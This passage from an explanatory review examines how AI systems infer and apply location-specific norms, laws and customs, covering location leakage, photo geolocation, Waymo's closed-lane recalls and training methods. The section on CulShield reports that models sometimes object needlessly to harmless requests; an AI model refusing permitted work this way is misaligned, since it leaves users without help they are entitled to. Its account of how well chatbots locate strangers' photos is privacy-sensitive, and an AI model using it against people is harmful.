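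This is compatible with the argument by Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) in *On "Nationology"* that nations account for most of the variation in values, because their finding is about the averages of towns and regions. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between individuals, so what remains is mainly the difference between countries. A country is therefore a good guide to what a town's residents think on average, but a poor guide to what an individual user thinks.

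A chatbot can therefore tell a visitor to Kano that most hosts expect shoes off, if the evidence shows this, but it shouldn't assume that a user from Kano agrees with the custom. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) argues that research on national culture often goes further than the ordinary fallacy and treats culture as determining what individuals do, leaving no room for other influences or their own choices. Developers could build the same mistake into a system by using regional estimates to fill in users' profiles.

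### Nobody appears to have tried it

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained or tested an AI model that infers a place's norms from those of similar or nearby places.

Social scientists have made similar inferences on a smaller scale. Obradovich and colleagues used Facebook interests to predict nearly 50 cultural traits, from generosity to gender bias, with an average correlation of 0.6 between predicted and measured traits. Van Pinxteren filled in missing survey answers by hand from countries assumed to be comparable. Egypt's missing answers came from neighbouring Sudan, but Burundi's answer about ethnic and national identity came from Morocco, thousands of kilometres away.

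Researchers could test this directly by hiding the survey results for some places, estimating them from the rest, and comparing the errors with those of simpler methods. The estimates would have to be more accurate than the national average and than a language model's answers from memory, since GPT-5 already estimates many countries' survey answers fairly well. Repeating the test with distance, language, religion and wealth in turn would show whether distance adds anything that the others don't.

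A realistic test would hide the data from whole groups of neighbouring countries at once. If researchers hid single districts at random, most would still have surveyed neighbours, and the task would be easier than the real one. The Afrobarometer can work only in countries with a minimum of peace and security, and conflicts often spread across borders, so a place without data may well have neighbours without data. Treating neighbours as independent evidence would be a mistake in this test, as it is in ordinary regressions. Claessens and colleagues simulated data in which nearby countries were strongly alike but two measures had no real connection, and such regressions still found a connection up to 77 percent of the time.

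## Working out which place matters

An estimate of what people in Kano expect is useful only if the system knows that a request concerns Kano, and users often don't mention the place.

Suppose someone who lives in Vienna is spending a night in Portland, Oregon, on the way to Jackson, Mississippi. They have a cold and ask a chatbot in German whether they can buy pseudoephedrine without a prescription. Before applying any local rule, the chatbot has to work out whether the answer depends on place, which place counts, and how precisely it needs to know that place.

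### Whether the answer depends on place

Some questions have the same answer everywhere. Janowicz and colleagues give the example "What is the speed of light?", and another is how pseudoephedrine unblocks a nose. The traveller's question depends on place because countries and states regulate the drug differently. Less obviously, what the traveller should look for on the shelf also depends on place, because brand names differ between countries.

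A system can ignore place when it matters, as when a model gives American rules to someone who never mentioned America. Systems also often bring place into answers that don't need it.

### Which place, and how precisely

The traveller's question could concern Vienna, Portland or Jackson. The pharmacy's location determines which law applies to the purchase, so the answer depends on whether they buy the drug tonight or tomorrow. Their current position matters if they want to know which pharmacies are still open. Vienna matters if they plan to take leftover tablets home, since Austria has its own rules on what people can bring in. Different parts of a single conversation can therefore depend on different places, which a system that stores only one "user location" can't represent.

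The system needs to know the place more precisely when the answer changes over shorter distances. For one small packet, it only needs to know that the pharmacy is in the United States, because no state generally requires a prescription any more. For a month's supply, it also needs to know the state, because Mississippi's 30-day limit is lower than Oregon's. To find the nearest open pharmacy, it needs the traveller's position to within a few streets.

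So the system can stop looking once the answer is the same for every remaining possible place. If the answers differ, it can ask the traveller, give both answers, or give the stricter limit, since anyone who stays within it complies in both states. Each is better than guessing, and none requires the traveller's coordinates.

### Sources of location

A chatbot can learn a location in at least six ways. The table shows what each would suggest about this traveller.

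| Source | What it suggests | How it can mislead | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | Jackson, if they mention it | Several US towns are called Jackson | The provider learns their plans, but they chose to share them |
| The phone's position | Portland, to within metres | It locates the phone, not the purchase | It can reveal a home, a hotel or a clinic |
| Account settings | Austria | People move or travel without updating them | Usually only a country, but kept for years |
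| Network address | Austria or Portland | Roaming and virtual private networks (VPNs) can hide the real country | Every request carries it automatically |
| Stored memory | Vienna, and perhaps the trip | Old plans look like current ones | It builds up a record of someone's movements |
| Inference from text or photos | Austria or Germany, from the language | It relies on what is typical of a group | The user may not know that it happened |

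When someone with an Austrian phone plan visits the United States, their network address can point to either country. A roaming phone often sends its data through its home operator, so websites receive an Austrian address. If the traveller switches to the hotel's wifi, the address is probably American.

The roaming phone's language, account settings and network address all point to Austria or at least fit it. All three reflect where the traveller normally lives, so a system that treated them as independent evidence would confidently choose the wrong place. The phone's own position is far more accurate, but it would still be the wrong place to use for a purchase in Jackson.

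The traveller's own words are the best source here, because only the traveller knows where they intend to buy the drug. Their words may still need checking, since a tourist who says "Jackson" could easily mean the ski town in Wyoming.

### The privacy cost

Janowicz and colleagues note that more context helps an AI system serve a user's goals but reduces the user's privacy, in ways that researchers don't yet understand well. They mention users' concerns about ChatGPT's memory as an example.

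Even naming a place in a question reveals something. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes a method for hiding personal details from the company that runs a model. It treats "Britain" as the private part of the request "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?" The traveller could get some of the same protection by asking about five states at once and reading only the answer they need, though the reply would be longer.

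People also reveal personal details without stating them. In a test reported in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), GPT-4.2 played a provider trying to guess a personal attribute of a user. It could guess about 55 percent of the attributes from the query alone, but this figure pools location with occupation, religion, interests, nationality and political leanings, so it doesn't measure how often a model can tell where someone is. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research concentrates too much on memorised data, cites earlier work in which models inferred location from ordinary conversation that contained no direct identifiers. It classes only 5.8 percent of published work as research on this kind of inference.

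Photos can reveal even more about location. *Position* also describes an April 2025 trend of people giving ChatGPT pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners, whose locations the o3 and o4-mini models often identified correctly. Later that year, *GEO-Detective* (2025) presented a photo-locating AI agent that more than halved the rate of "unknown" answers and was more accurate on difficult images.

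The usual tests have understated how well general chatbots locate photos compared with specialised tools. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, examined five collections of test photos. In four of them, 56 to 98 percent of the photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data the specialised tools trained on or searched. A specialised tool could therefore locate a photo by matching it to others from the same person's trip.

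When the researchers separated the photographers, the share of street-level photos that PLONK, a specialised tool, placed in the right country fell from 73 to 47 percent. Removing the same number of photos at random changed the accuracy of the tools they retrained by at most 1.24 points. Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, which don't use these collections, rose to first and second place on both rebuilt tests. Some of the photos could still have been in the two models' pre-training data, since they were on public websites. Even so, locating a stranger's photo probably no longer requires a specialised tool.

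The same ability could help the traveller, who might send a picture of the street outside the hotel and ask for the nearest pharmacy. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) proposes that a model should adjust the precision of its answer to the scene, so that it can be more exact about a public landmark than about a private home. The idea comes from the theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context, not on the type of information. By that standard, a system can use the traveller's position to find a pharmacy but should not pass it to an advertiser looking for people with colds.

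The model can't settle the matter from the scene alone, though, because the same picture of a house may come from its owner or from someone stalking the owner.

### Location leakage

Many developers avoid the first decision by giving the model the user's location with every request. This can cause location leakage, in which the user's location appears in an answer to a question unrelated to location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) measured how often this happens in five models.

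They used 100 open-ended requests that don't depend on place, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." They repeated each one for 193 countries, which gave 19,300 answers for most combinations of model and method. They inserted the country in three ways:

- A **profile block** above the user's message contained a line such as "Location: Kiribati".
- The **system prompt**, the developer's standing instructions to the model, mentioned that the user was in that country.
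- A **hybrid** used both.

The table shows the percentage of answers that named the user's country.

| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3 | 21.6 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 12.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3 | 12.2 | 10.3 |

When Col and Chan gave no location, the leakage rate was 0.04 percent or less for every model, but with a location it was always at least 3.8 percent. When asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". The models also leaked on a second set of 52 creative writing prompts, where Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.5 to 21.3 percent with the hybrid method.

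Where the location appeared in the prompt made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked about four times as often when the location was in the profile block as when it was in the system prompt. A developer could perhaps reduce leakage by moving the information, but the best position varies by model, since GPT-5-nano leaked more with the system prompt. The wording may matter too, because the system prompt that Col and Chan print ends with an instruction to "avoid being generic", which could encourage a model to use the one specific detail it has about the user.

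### What the leakage figures measure

Col and Chan report in their abstract that leakage rose to as much as 793 times the baseline. This figure comes from dividing Llama's 31.72 percent by the baseline rate of 0.04 percent. But the 0.04 is rounded from 8 answers out of 19,300, and dividing the counts directly, 6,121 by 8, gives 765.

Even that ratio is very uncertain, because a count as small as 8 can easily vary by chance. If the leaks are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, which puts the ratio between about 390 and 1,770. The rise in leakage of nearly 32 percentage points is more informative.

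The baseline is also low partly because Col and Chan's formula counts an answer as a leak only if it names the one country assigned to that run. Suppose Llama, without any location, mentioned a country in 8 percent of its answers and chose evenly among all 193. The expected number of leaks would be 19,300 × 0.08 / 193, which is 8, the number they found. The ratio therefore can't show whether the location made Llama mention countries more often or only changed which countries it mentioned. Comparing how often the answers named any country, with and without a location, would show this.

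In other ways, the method undercounts leakage. A program searched each answer for the country's name, or for any word in that name with more than three letters, so it would miss an answer that mentioned only a city, a river or a local dish. The paper's examples include an answer that mentions Bishkek for a user in Kyrgyzstan and one that mentions Sydney for a user in Australia, but the program would count these only if they also named the country. The researchers also cut every answer to 500 characters, so they may have missed later references.

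*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (August 2026) gives another reason to think that name-matching misses something. The researchers gave models a task along with 15 randomly chosen memories about a user, then tested whether the output revealed that a particular memory had been present. They concluded that stored memories can leak in more ways than word-for-word repetition. If the traveller posts a chatbot's birthday poem online, the poem could hint at where they live without naming Vienna.

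Col and Chan also tried replacing the country with the word "Unknown". Llama's leakage rate was then 0.48 percent with the profile block, 2.23 percent with the system prompt and 2.86 percent with both. They conclude that the profile's format affects the output even when it contains no place. Some answers support this, such as one that refers to "the kingdom of Unknown". But in these runs an answer counted as a leak if it contained "Unknown", while the baseline of 8 was a count of country names. "Unknown" is also an ordinary word that appears in plenty of stories. To find out how much the format matters, the researchers would need to know how often Llama uses the word without a profile, which they don't report.

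The paper's figures for Llama with the profile block are doubtful. It gives a leak rate of 22.29 percent and a count of 1,714 leaks, but 1,714 is only 8.9 percent of 19,300. Either one of the numbers is wrong or this run had fewer answers.

### Whether leakage does harm, and how to avoid it

Naming the user's country is sometimes fine. Gemini 3 Flash set the plot of an action film in Sydney for an Australian user, who may prefer that to another film set in New York. Col and Chan accept that many applications are meant to adapt to the user's location. Leakage is a more serious problem when the location is wrong, when the reference is a stereotype, or when the user plans to show the text to other people.

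Col and Chan tried to train leakage out of two models by pairing every country with the same neutral response, so that the models would learn to ignore the location. Llama's leakage rate went from 13.74 to 13.56 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 12.80 to 12.88 percent, and either change could be chance. They conclude that the tendency comes from pre-training and that light training therefore can't remove it, but their result shows only that this training didn't work on two small models.

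A simpler remedy is to keep the location out of the prompt until the model needs it. A developer can store it separately and let the model request it, much as a phone app asks for permission to use the user's position. The prompt for a birthday poem would then not include the word "Austria". This also helps privacy because the model handles the location less often. But the model has to recognize when an answer depends on place. If it treats the traveller's question as one about chemistry, it won't request the location.

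### Machines that move

If the traveller takes a driverless taxi to the pharmacy, the car can't rely on its passenger to say which place matters. It has to identify its lane and the rules that apply there at that moment, and act on them within seconds. Hoopes's *Spatial Alignment* is about machines of this kind, which is why it calls for verifiable location, a way to discover local rules, and proof of compliance.

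Location has to be verifiable because some operators, such as the owner of a vessel that fishes inside a marine reserve, would gain from faking it. Hoopes wants to combine several types of evidence so that a single forged signal isn't enough to fake a location.

A device could protect privacy by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vessel could prove that it was outside the reserve without giving its coordinates. The device could also check the rules inside a sealed part of its processor that even the operator can't read. However, a zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the data used to produce it. If someone feeds the receiver a false satellite signal, the device will produce a valid proof for the wrong position.

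For the second requirement, Hoopes imagines that a device could look up the rules that apply where it is, in a form it can use. Parts of this already exist. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 requires member states that set up special zones for drones to publish them, with their period of validity, in a common digital format. Several classes of drone must be able to load this information and warn the pilot of a possible breach. This is a form of geofencing, the use of a digital boundary to control where a machine goes, although here the pilot can ignore the warning. For roads, the US Department of Transportation has supported a shared format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which road agencies can use to publish where and when lanes are closed.

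In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced that local emergency officials can send manufacturers of driverless cars an electronic "do not enter" zone. The manufacturer has two minutes to direct its cars out of the area, and no others may enter until the incident is over. The authority sends the rule to the machine's operator, whereas in Hoopes's scheme the machine requests it. Sending the rule suits an emergency, because a car that checked for rules once an hour could drive into a fire before its next check.

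California's answer to the third requirement is more conventional than Hoopes's. Manufacturers must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles at each stage and present a structured argument that their cars are safe. After that, the police can report a car's traffic violations to its manufacturer, and the DMV can limit where and when a fleet operates. The state gets evidence in advance and can impose penalties afterwards, but it doesn't get the proof of compliance for each place that Hoopes has in mind.

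Hoopes warns that without common standards, each manufacturer will decide for itself how its machines behave in different places, and the people who live there will have no say. The essay describes early working systems but gives no test results, so it is better evidence of what such machines would need than of whether the proposed tools can meet those needs.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

A lane closure is a local rule that covers a short stretch of road for a few hours. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had trouble with this kind of rule throughout 2026.

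Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo reviewed six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, then recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

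Nothing in the report suggests that the cars had the wrong location. Waymo gives two possible causes for the defect: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A digital list of closures would help with the first, especially in Phoenix, where the closures were planned in advance. It would help much less with the second, because the software could have the closure on its list and still steer the car into the closed lane to avoid another hazard.

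The June update addressed both causes. It helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The update didn't stop the incidents, and without figures for freeway miles driven before and after it, these counts can't show whether it made them rarer. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

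In the same period, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing both the construction zones and this incident. No published list of closures would have included the traffic break, because police create these breaks on the spot.

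Police officers can also set a rule with a gesture. A Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating its software for such situations by 6 November. A human driver normally understands that an instruction to stop still applies when a truck briefly hides the officer.

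Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed lanes as of 30 November. Its temporary fix is to keep all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles off freeways nationwide. This rule is much cruder than "don't enter a closed lane", but a car can follow it with an ordinary map.

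## Getting a model to apply local knowledge

A language model can often state what people in a country expect and then give advice that ignores it. In Indonesia, for example, people generally don't open a gift as soon as they receive it. Suppose a chatbot knows that a birthday party is in Jakarta, and the host asks what to do with a present a guest has just handed over. Developers have four main ways to make the chatbot's answer follow the custom.

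| Method | Where the local knowledge comes from | What a changed rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the place in the prompt | The model's memory | A newer model |
| Retrieval | Documents or a database, at the time of the question | An update to the source |
| Training on local examples | Sample answers, absorbed during training | New examples and more training |
| Training to reason over a written specification | A rulebook, absorbed during training | A new entry, new examples and more training |

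### Naming the country

The simplest method is to add a sentence such as "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" to the prompt. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with a test called CultureLens. The test is based on profiles of 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to social customs. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted customs from the profiles and turned them into 9,261 short scenarios, one per custom, that didn't mention the country.

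For each scenario, DeepSeek also wrote a sentence naming the country, a true statement of the custom, a false statement of the opposite, and two possible answers. For 3,495 scenarios, it added a relevant value, such as the importance of not offending others. The researchers could include or leave out each piece separately.

In the tests, three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B) either chose between the two answers or wrote their own advice. Two other models judged whether the written advice matched the documented custom, and they agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the custom.

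| What the prompt added to the scenario | Two options, lowest to highest model | Free answer: Llama | Free answer: Gemma | Free answer: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 to 77.8 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 75.6 to 87.3 | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| A true statement of the custom | 85.6 to 97.8 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| The country and a true statement | 93.4 to 98.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
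| The country and a false statement | 29.1 to 44.0 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When told only the country, the models chose the documented conduct in 76 to 87 percent of the two-option questions. But they chose it at least 70 percent of the time even without knowing the country, so the scores are high largely because the customs hold in many places or the documented options sound more polite. In the free answers, which are closer to what a chatbot's users see, the models followed the custom only 58 to 75 percent of the time.

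When the prompt named no country, the models behaved as if they were in the United States. Their open-ended answers matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues compared each model's activations just before it answered, with and without the country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the activations least in all three models. Country names that changed the activations more also tended to improve the advice more, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

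Stating a value as well as the country raised the share of good free answers by another 8 to 13 percentage points. Stating only the value did no better overall than stating only the country, since the host in Jakarta can't tell from "avoid giving offence" whether opening the present would offend.

Naming the place can only bring out what the model learned in training, so it won't help with a drug limit that Mississippi changed last month. Adding the country to every request can also cause location leakage.

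### Looking the rule up

A retrieval system turns the request into a search query, and its answers depend on what it searches. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared passages retrieved from a database they built from four collections of cultural information with passages retrieved through Google web search. They used small models from 2024 and tried web search only with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

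On questions about everyday life in Ethiopia, Gemini was right 60.3 percent of the time on its own, 62.9 percent at best with the database, and 74.2 percent with web search. Asked for the country's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own, but with web search it chose the correct answer, a club called Ethiopian Coffee.

The database lacked many of the facts, and its passages often matched the country but not the situation, or the situation but not the country. It also leaned towards the United States, which was the subject of 19 percent of the entries in one of the four collections and 25 percent in another.

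Web search had its own drawbacks. One test asked for the nationality of a person described only as, say, "a fighter", and counted a response as correct only if the model said it was unsure. With web search, Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also asked 90 people from ten countries to rate Gemini's stories set in their own country. Neither source significantly changed how culturally informed the stories seemed (p = 0.83), partly because Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story when it used web search.

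Janowicz and colleagues suggest retrieving from a geographic knowledge graph, a database of short statements that each link two things by a named relation. A graph can attach a place and a period to every statement. For Oregon, one entry could say that pseudoephedrine required a prescription until 2022, and another that it has required ID since then. The system would retrieve the first entry for a question about a purchase in 2019 and the second for a question about today. When legislators change a rule, an editor adds an end date to the old entry and creates a new one.

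Explicit statements in a graph suit law better than custom. The customary rule about gifts in Indonesia, for example, has no start date, doesn't hold in every family, and may come from a single guidebook. Graphs can store contradictory claims, but Janowicz and colleagues concede that systems built on such statements struggle to reason with contradictions, errors and gaps.

### When the source is wrong

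Retrieved text can be outdated, stereotyped or false, and CultureLens shows how much false information can harm a model's answers. When the prompt named Indonesia and then said that people there open gifts immediately, the models mostly repeated the error. Across all the scenarios, only 16 to 43 percent of free-form answers followed the real custom when the prompt contained false information. All three models did better with no information, following the custom in 40 to 52 percent of answers.

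Naming the country alongside the false statement made two of the models follow the real custom less often. Without the country, Llama followed it in 28.4 percent of answers and Gemma in 25.7 percent, and both rates fell by about 10 points when the country was named. Naming the country seems to have made the false claim more credible. Llama restated the false custom as fact in 75 percent of its answers, Gemma in 85 percent and Qwen in 58 percent.

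How the prompt presented the claim mattered even more. Arif and colleagues kept the wording of the false statement and changed the text around it, using a sample of 400 scenarios for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen. The table shows the percentage of free answers that still followed the real custom.

| Model | Credited to a guide to local customs | No source | Described as hearsay | Put before the country, not after it | User then expresses doubt |
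|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.5 | 18.0 | 30.5 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Gemma | 7.5 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 48.0 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 91.0 |

This is a problem for retrieval, because retrieved passages usually come with a source. A developer could label weak sources as hearsay, but the comparison covers only false statements, so it can't show whether the label would also make models dismiss true ones.

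Some of this deference is reasonable. A model can't check a guidebook, and a user who describes their own family's habits is usually right. The Cultural Atlas is also only one source, and not everyone in a country shares the common expectations it describes. But the models rarely mentioned a conflict with what they had learned. Among the answers that failed to follow the real custom, only 5 to 14 percent expressed any doubt.

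Arif and colleagues then tested whether the false statement had displaced knowledge the models could otherwise use. Language models draw on earlier words through a mechanism called attention, which the researchers blocked for the words of the false statement in Llama and Gemma. The share of answers that followed the real custom rose from 18 to 58 percent for Llama and from 14 to 67 percent for Gemma. In scenarios that the models had answered correctly when given only the country, the share rose to 89 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Gemma.

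Blocking a sentence everywhere in the model is nearly the same as deleting it, so the recovery is unsurprising. Blocking it in only a few layers is more informative. Doing so in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73 percent of the effect, and in six of Gemma's 48 layers, 86 percent. The models took in true and false statements at the same layers, which suggests that they did little to check either. For Qwen, whose design doesn't allow this kind of blocking, overwriting the model's internal record of the sentence raised the share by 29.5 points.

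A wrong source is therefore worse than none, but retrieval can still pay off on average. Let C be the percentage of good answers with only the country named, T the percentage with a true statement added, and F the percentage with a false one. Retrieval improves the average if the proportion of retrieved statements that are true is higher than:

(C − F) / (T − F)

For Llama this is (58.2 − 17.6) / (92.6 − 17.6), or 54 percent. It is 61 percent for Gemma and 60 percent for Qwen. If every statement came with a guide's name, and the name didn't change the effect of true statements, Qwen's threshold would rise to about 77 percent. A model that already knows a country well needs a more reliable source, because false statements can spoil more answers it would otherwise get right. The source also has to be reliable for each country separately. A guide that is right 90 percent of the time overall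 but usually wrong about Chad would make answers about Chad worse.

### Training on local examples

Developers can also collect questions about particular places, write good answers to them, and train the model further on the pairs, as SafeWorld did. Companies are starting to do something similar for whole countries. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a plan to post-train ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates so that it would speak the local Arabic dialect fluently and follow content restrictions based on Emirati law.

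In CultureLens, training on ordinary examples had a side effect. Arif and colleagues trained one version of each model on questions that named only the country, and a second version on those questions plus others that stated a value, a true custom or a false custom. When the custom was false, the sample answer corrected it before giving advice. The ranges below, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, show the percentage of free answers that followed the custom on new questions about the countries in the training data.

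| Training | Country named | Country and true statement | Country and false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 to 73.7 | 93.3 to 95.2 | 16.8 to 40.8 |
| Country-only examples | 70.4 to 78.2 | 99.6 to 100.0 | 4.0 to 15.3 |
| All the examples | 70.1 to 76.8 | 86.9 to 90.0 | 85.4 to 92.4 |

Training on country-only examples improved the models' unaided answers but made them even more likely to accept a false statement. Training on the full set raised the share of good answers to a false statement to 85–92 percent, and to 86–93 percent for eight countries that were not in the training data. When the statement was true, the share of good answers fell by 5 to 7 points.

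Oddly, after the full training, the models did better with a false statement than with no statement at all. Llama scored 85.4 percent with a false statement and 70.1 percent with none. This is likely because any statement about gifts, true or false, narrows an open question to an easier choice between opening the present now and opening it later. DeepSeek also wrote the false statements in both the training data and the test, so the trained models may partly have learned to recognise how it words a false custom.

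This kind of training could backfire when rules change. If a model learned that Mississippi requires a prescription for all pseudoephedrine, and then learned to correct statements that conflict with its knowledge, it might reject the current statute when a search retrieves it. CultureLens doesn't test this, because its true statements are all meant to be current. Developers would also need to train the model on cases where the retrieved document is right and the model's memory is out of date.

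A second method from 2026 is meant to close the gap between knowing a taboo and respecting it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CulShield, a test covering 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some questions ask about a taboo directly, such as whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. Others are traps that hide the taboo in an innocent-looking request. A third kind changes the country so that the taboo no longer applies, to catch models that object too often.

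All 12 models and model settings tested failed most of the traps, at rates of 64 to 92 percent depending on the model and the language. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of needless objections, at 11 percent of the English cases, but it failed 87 percent of the English traps. It may have failed more because of a general tendency not to give warnings than because of a lack of knowledge.

He and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini recognised a taboo but violated it anyway in 68 percent of the English cases. This probably overstates the gap between recognising taboos and respecting them. They credited GPT-4o-mini with recognising 95 percent of the taboos, although it answered only 76 percent of the direct questions correctly. There were more than three direct questions per taboo on average, and a model apparently didn't need to get them all right to receive credit.

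The researchers then trained three small models on new trap questions with culturally careful answers, mixed with questions based on the World Values Survey. The share of taboos that the models both recognised and respected in English rose from 29 to 75 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 29 to 84 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B.

Training on trap questions alone cut violations from 67.5 to 22 percent but also lowered accuracy on the direct questions from 75.6 to 69 percent. He and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to models reacting to sensitive words without considering the country, and they added the survey questions to prevent this. Their main results don't show how often the trained models objected needlessly, so it isn't clear how well the survey questions worked.

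### Reasoning over a written specification

The remaining method gives the model rules instead of only examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to apply its safety policies. The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy text in the prompt, have the model answer requests while reasoning about that text, and then delete the text from the saved examples.
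3. Train the model on these examples, so that it learns both what the policies say and how to reason about them.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a second model that can read the policies and scores the answers.

In earlier methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers used the policies only to judge which answers were good, and the model had to infer the rules from those judgments. OpenAI reports that o1, trained with the new method, was better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests.

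The model learns the policies during training because they are too long to include with every request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) adds that relying on policy text in the prompt can slow a model down and can lead it to miss a specific instruction. But when a rule changes, a model that learned it in training needs new examples and another round of training.

Janowicz and colleagues propose extending this method to places. The model would learn a specification with regional entries, recognise when a question needs one, and reason about the entry before answering. For the party in Jakarta, it would recall the entry for Indonesia, which covers gifts, and advise the host to put the present aside.

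They argue that such a specification is harder to write than a safety policy because safety has only two cases, answering and refusing. OpenAI's policies also allow a third, a safe partial answer, but a regional specification is still much harder to write than a list of refusals. A rule against helping someone build a bomb applies everywhere, so one version is enough, while SafeWorld's database needed about 14,000 rules for just 50 countries.

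Each regional entry would need a place, a period and an indication of how binding it is. Mississippi's limit on pseudoephedrine is law, the Indonesian custom is an expectation that a family may ignore, and residents of almost any town disagree about privacy. A model would be wrong to treat the custom or any one view on privacy as a command.

Entries can also conflict with one another or with rules that apply everywhere, so the specification needs to set which takes priority. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, barred localisation from overriding any principle ranked above a "guideline", the weakest level in the document, except where the law requires it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) added that localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.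 A rule like this limits what a regional entry can change, but it doesn't help with writing the entry.

Gaps are also more of a problem here than in a safety policy. A cautious model can refuse a request that a safety policy doesn't clearly cover, but it would be absurd to refuse to tell the host what to do with a present. Without an entry for Indonesia, the model would probably fall back on American habits.

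Software can do only some of the policy writing. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) notes that researchers have worked less on creating or refining safety policies automatically than on using them. One existing approach has GPT-4 apply a draft policy, then looks for ambiguities in the policy wherever GPT-4's labels differ from people's. For a policy on customs in Kano, the human labels would have to come from people from Kano.

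No published study appears to have tested deliberative alignment with a full set of regional rules. In the closest study, *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) had models write short descriptions of the norms in 18 countries from a few World Values Survey results. They then either put the norms in the prompt or trained the model to reason with them unprompted. They scored the model out of 100 on how close its answers to other survey questions came to each country's most common answers.

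A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 65.55 without help, 67.21 with sample survey answers but no norms in the prompt, 68.24 with the norms in the prompt, and 66.90 after training on the norms. The gains were small, and training raised the score only about half as much as putting the norms in the prompt. It is also unclear whether reasoning was essential, since Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, rose from 66.56 to 68.86 with the same norms in its prompt, slightly above the reasoning model's best score.

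Wang and colleagues also tried basing the norms on the full ranking of survey answers instead of only the most common one. With these norms in the prompt, the score fell to 65.94. They suggest that the extra answers acted as noise, but their test counts only the majority answer as correct. To match L on a question of values, a system would need the minority answers too.

Developers could train a model to identify the relevant place, date and level of government, and to indicate how binding a rule is, while having it retrieve the rules from a database that people could update. They would then not need to retrain the model whenever the rules changed, but it would still need to detect incorrect entries.

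### A separate model that writes down the norms

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first, a norm generator, reads the request and writes the local norms that apply. The second receives the request and the norms and writes the answer. Only the generator needs training, so one generator can serve many chatbots. People can also inspect the norms before the second model uses them.

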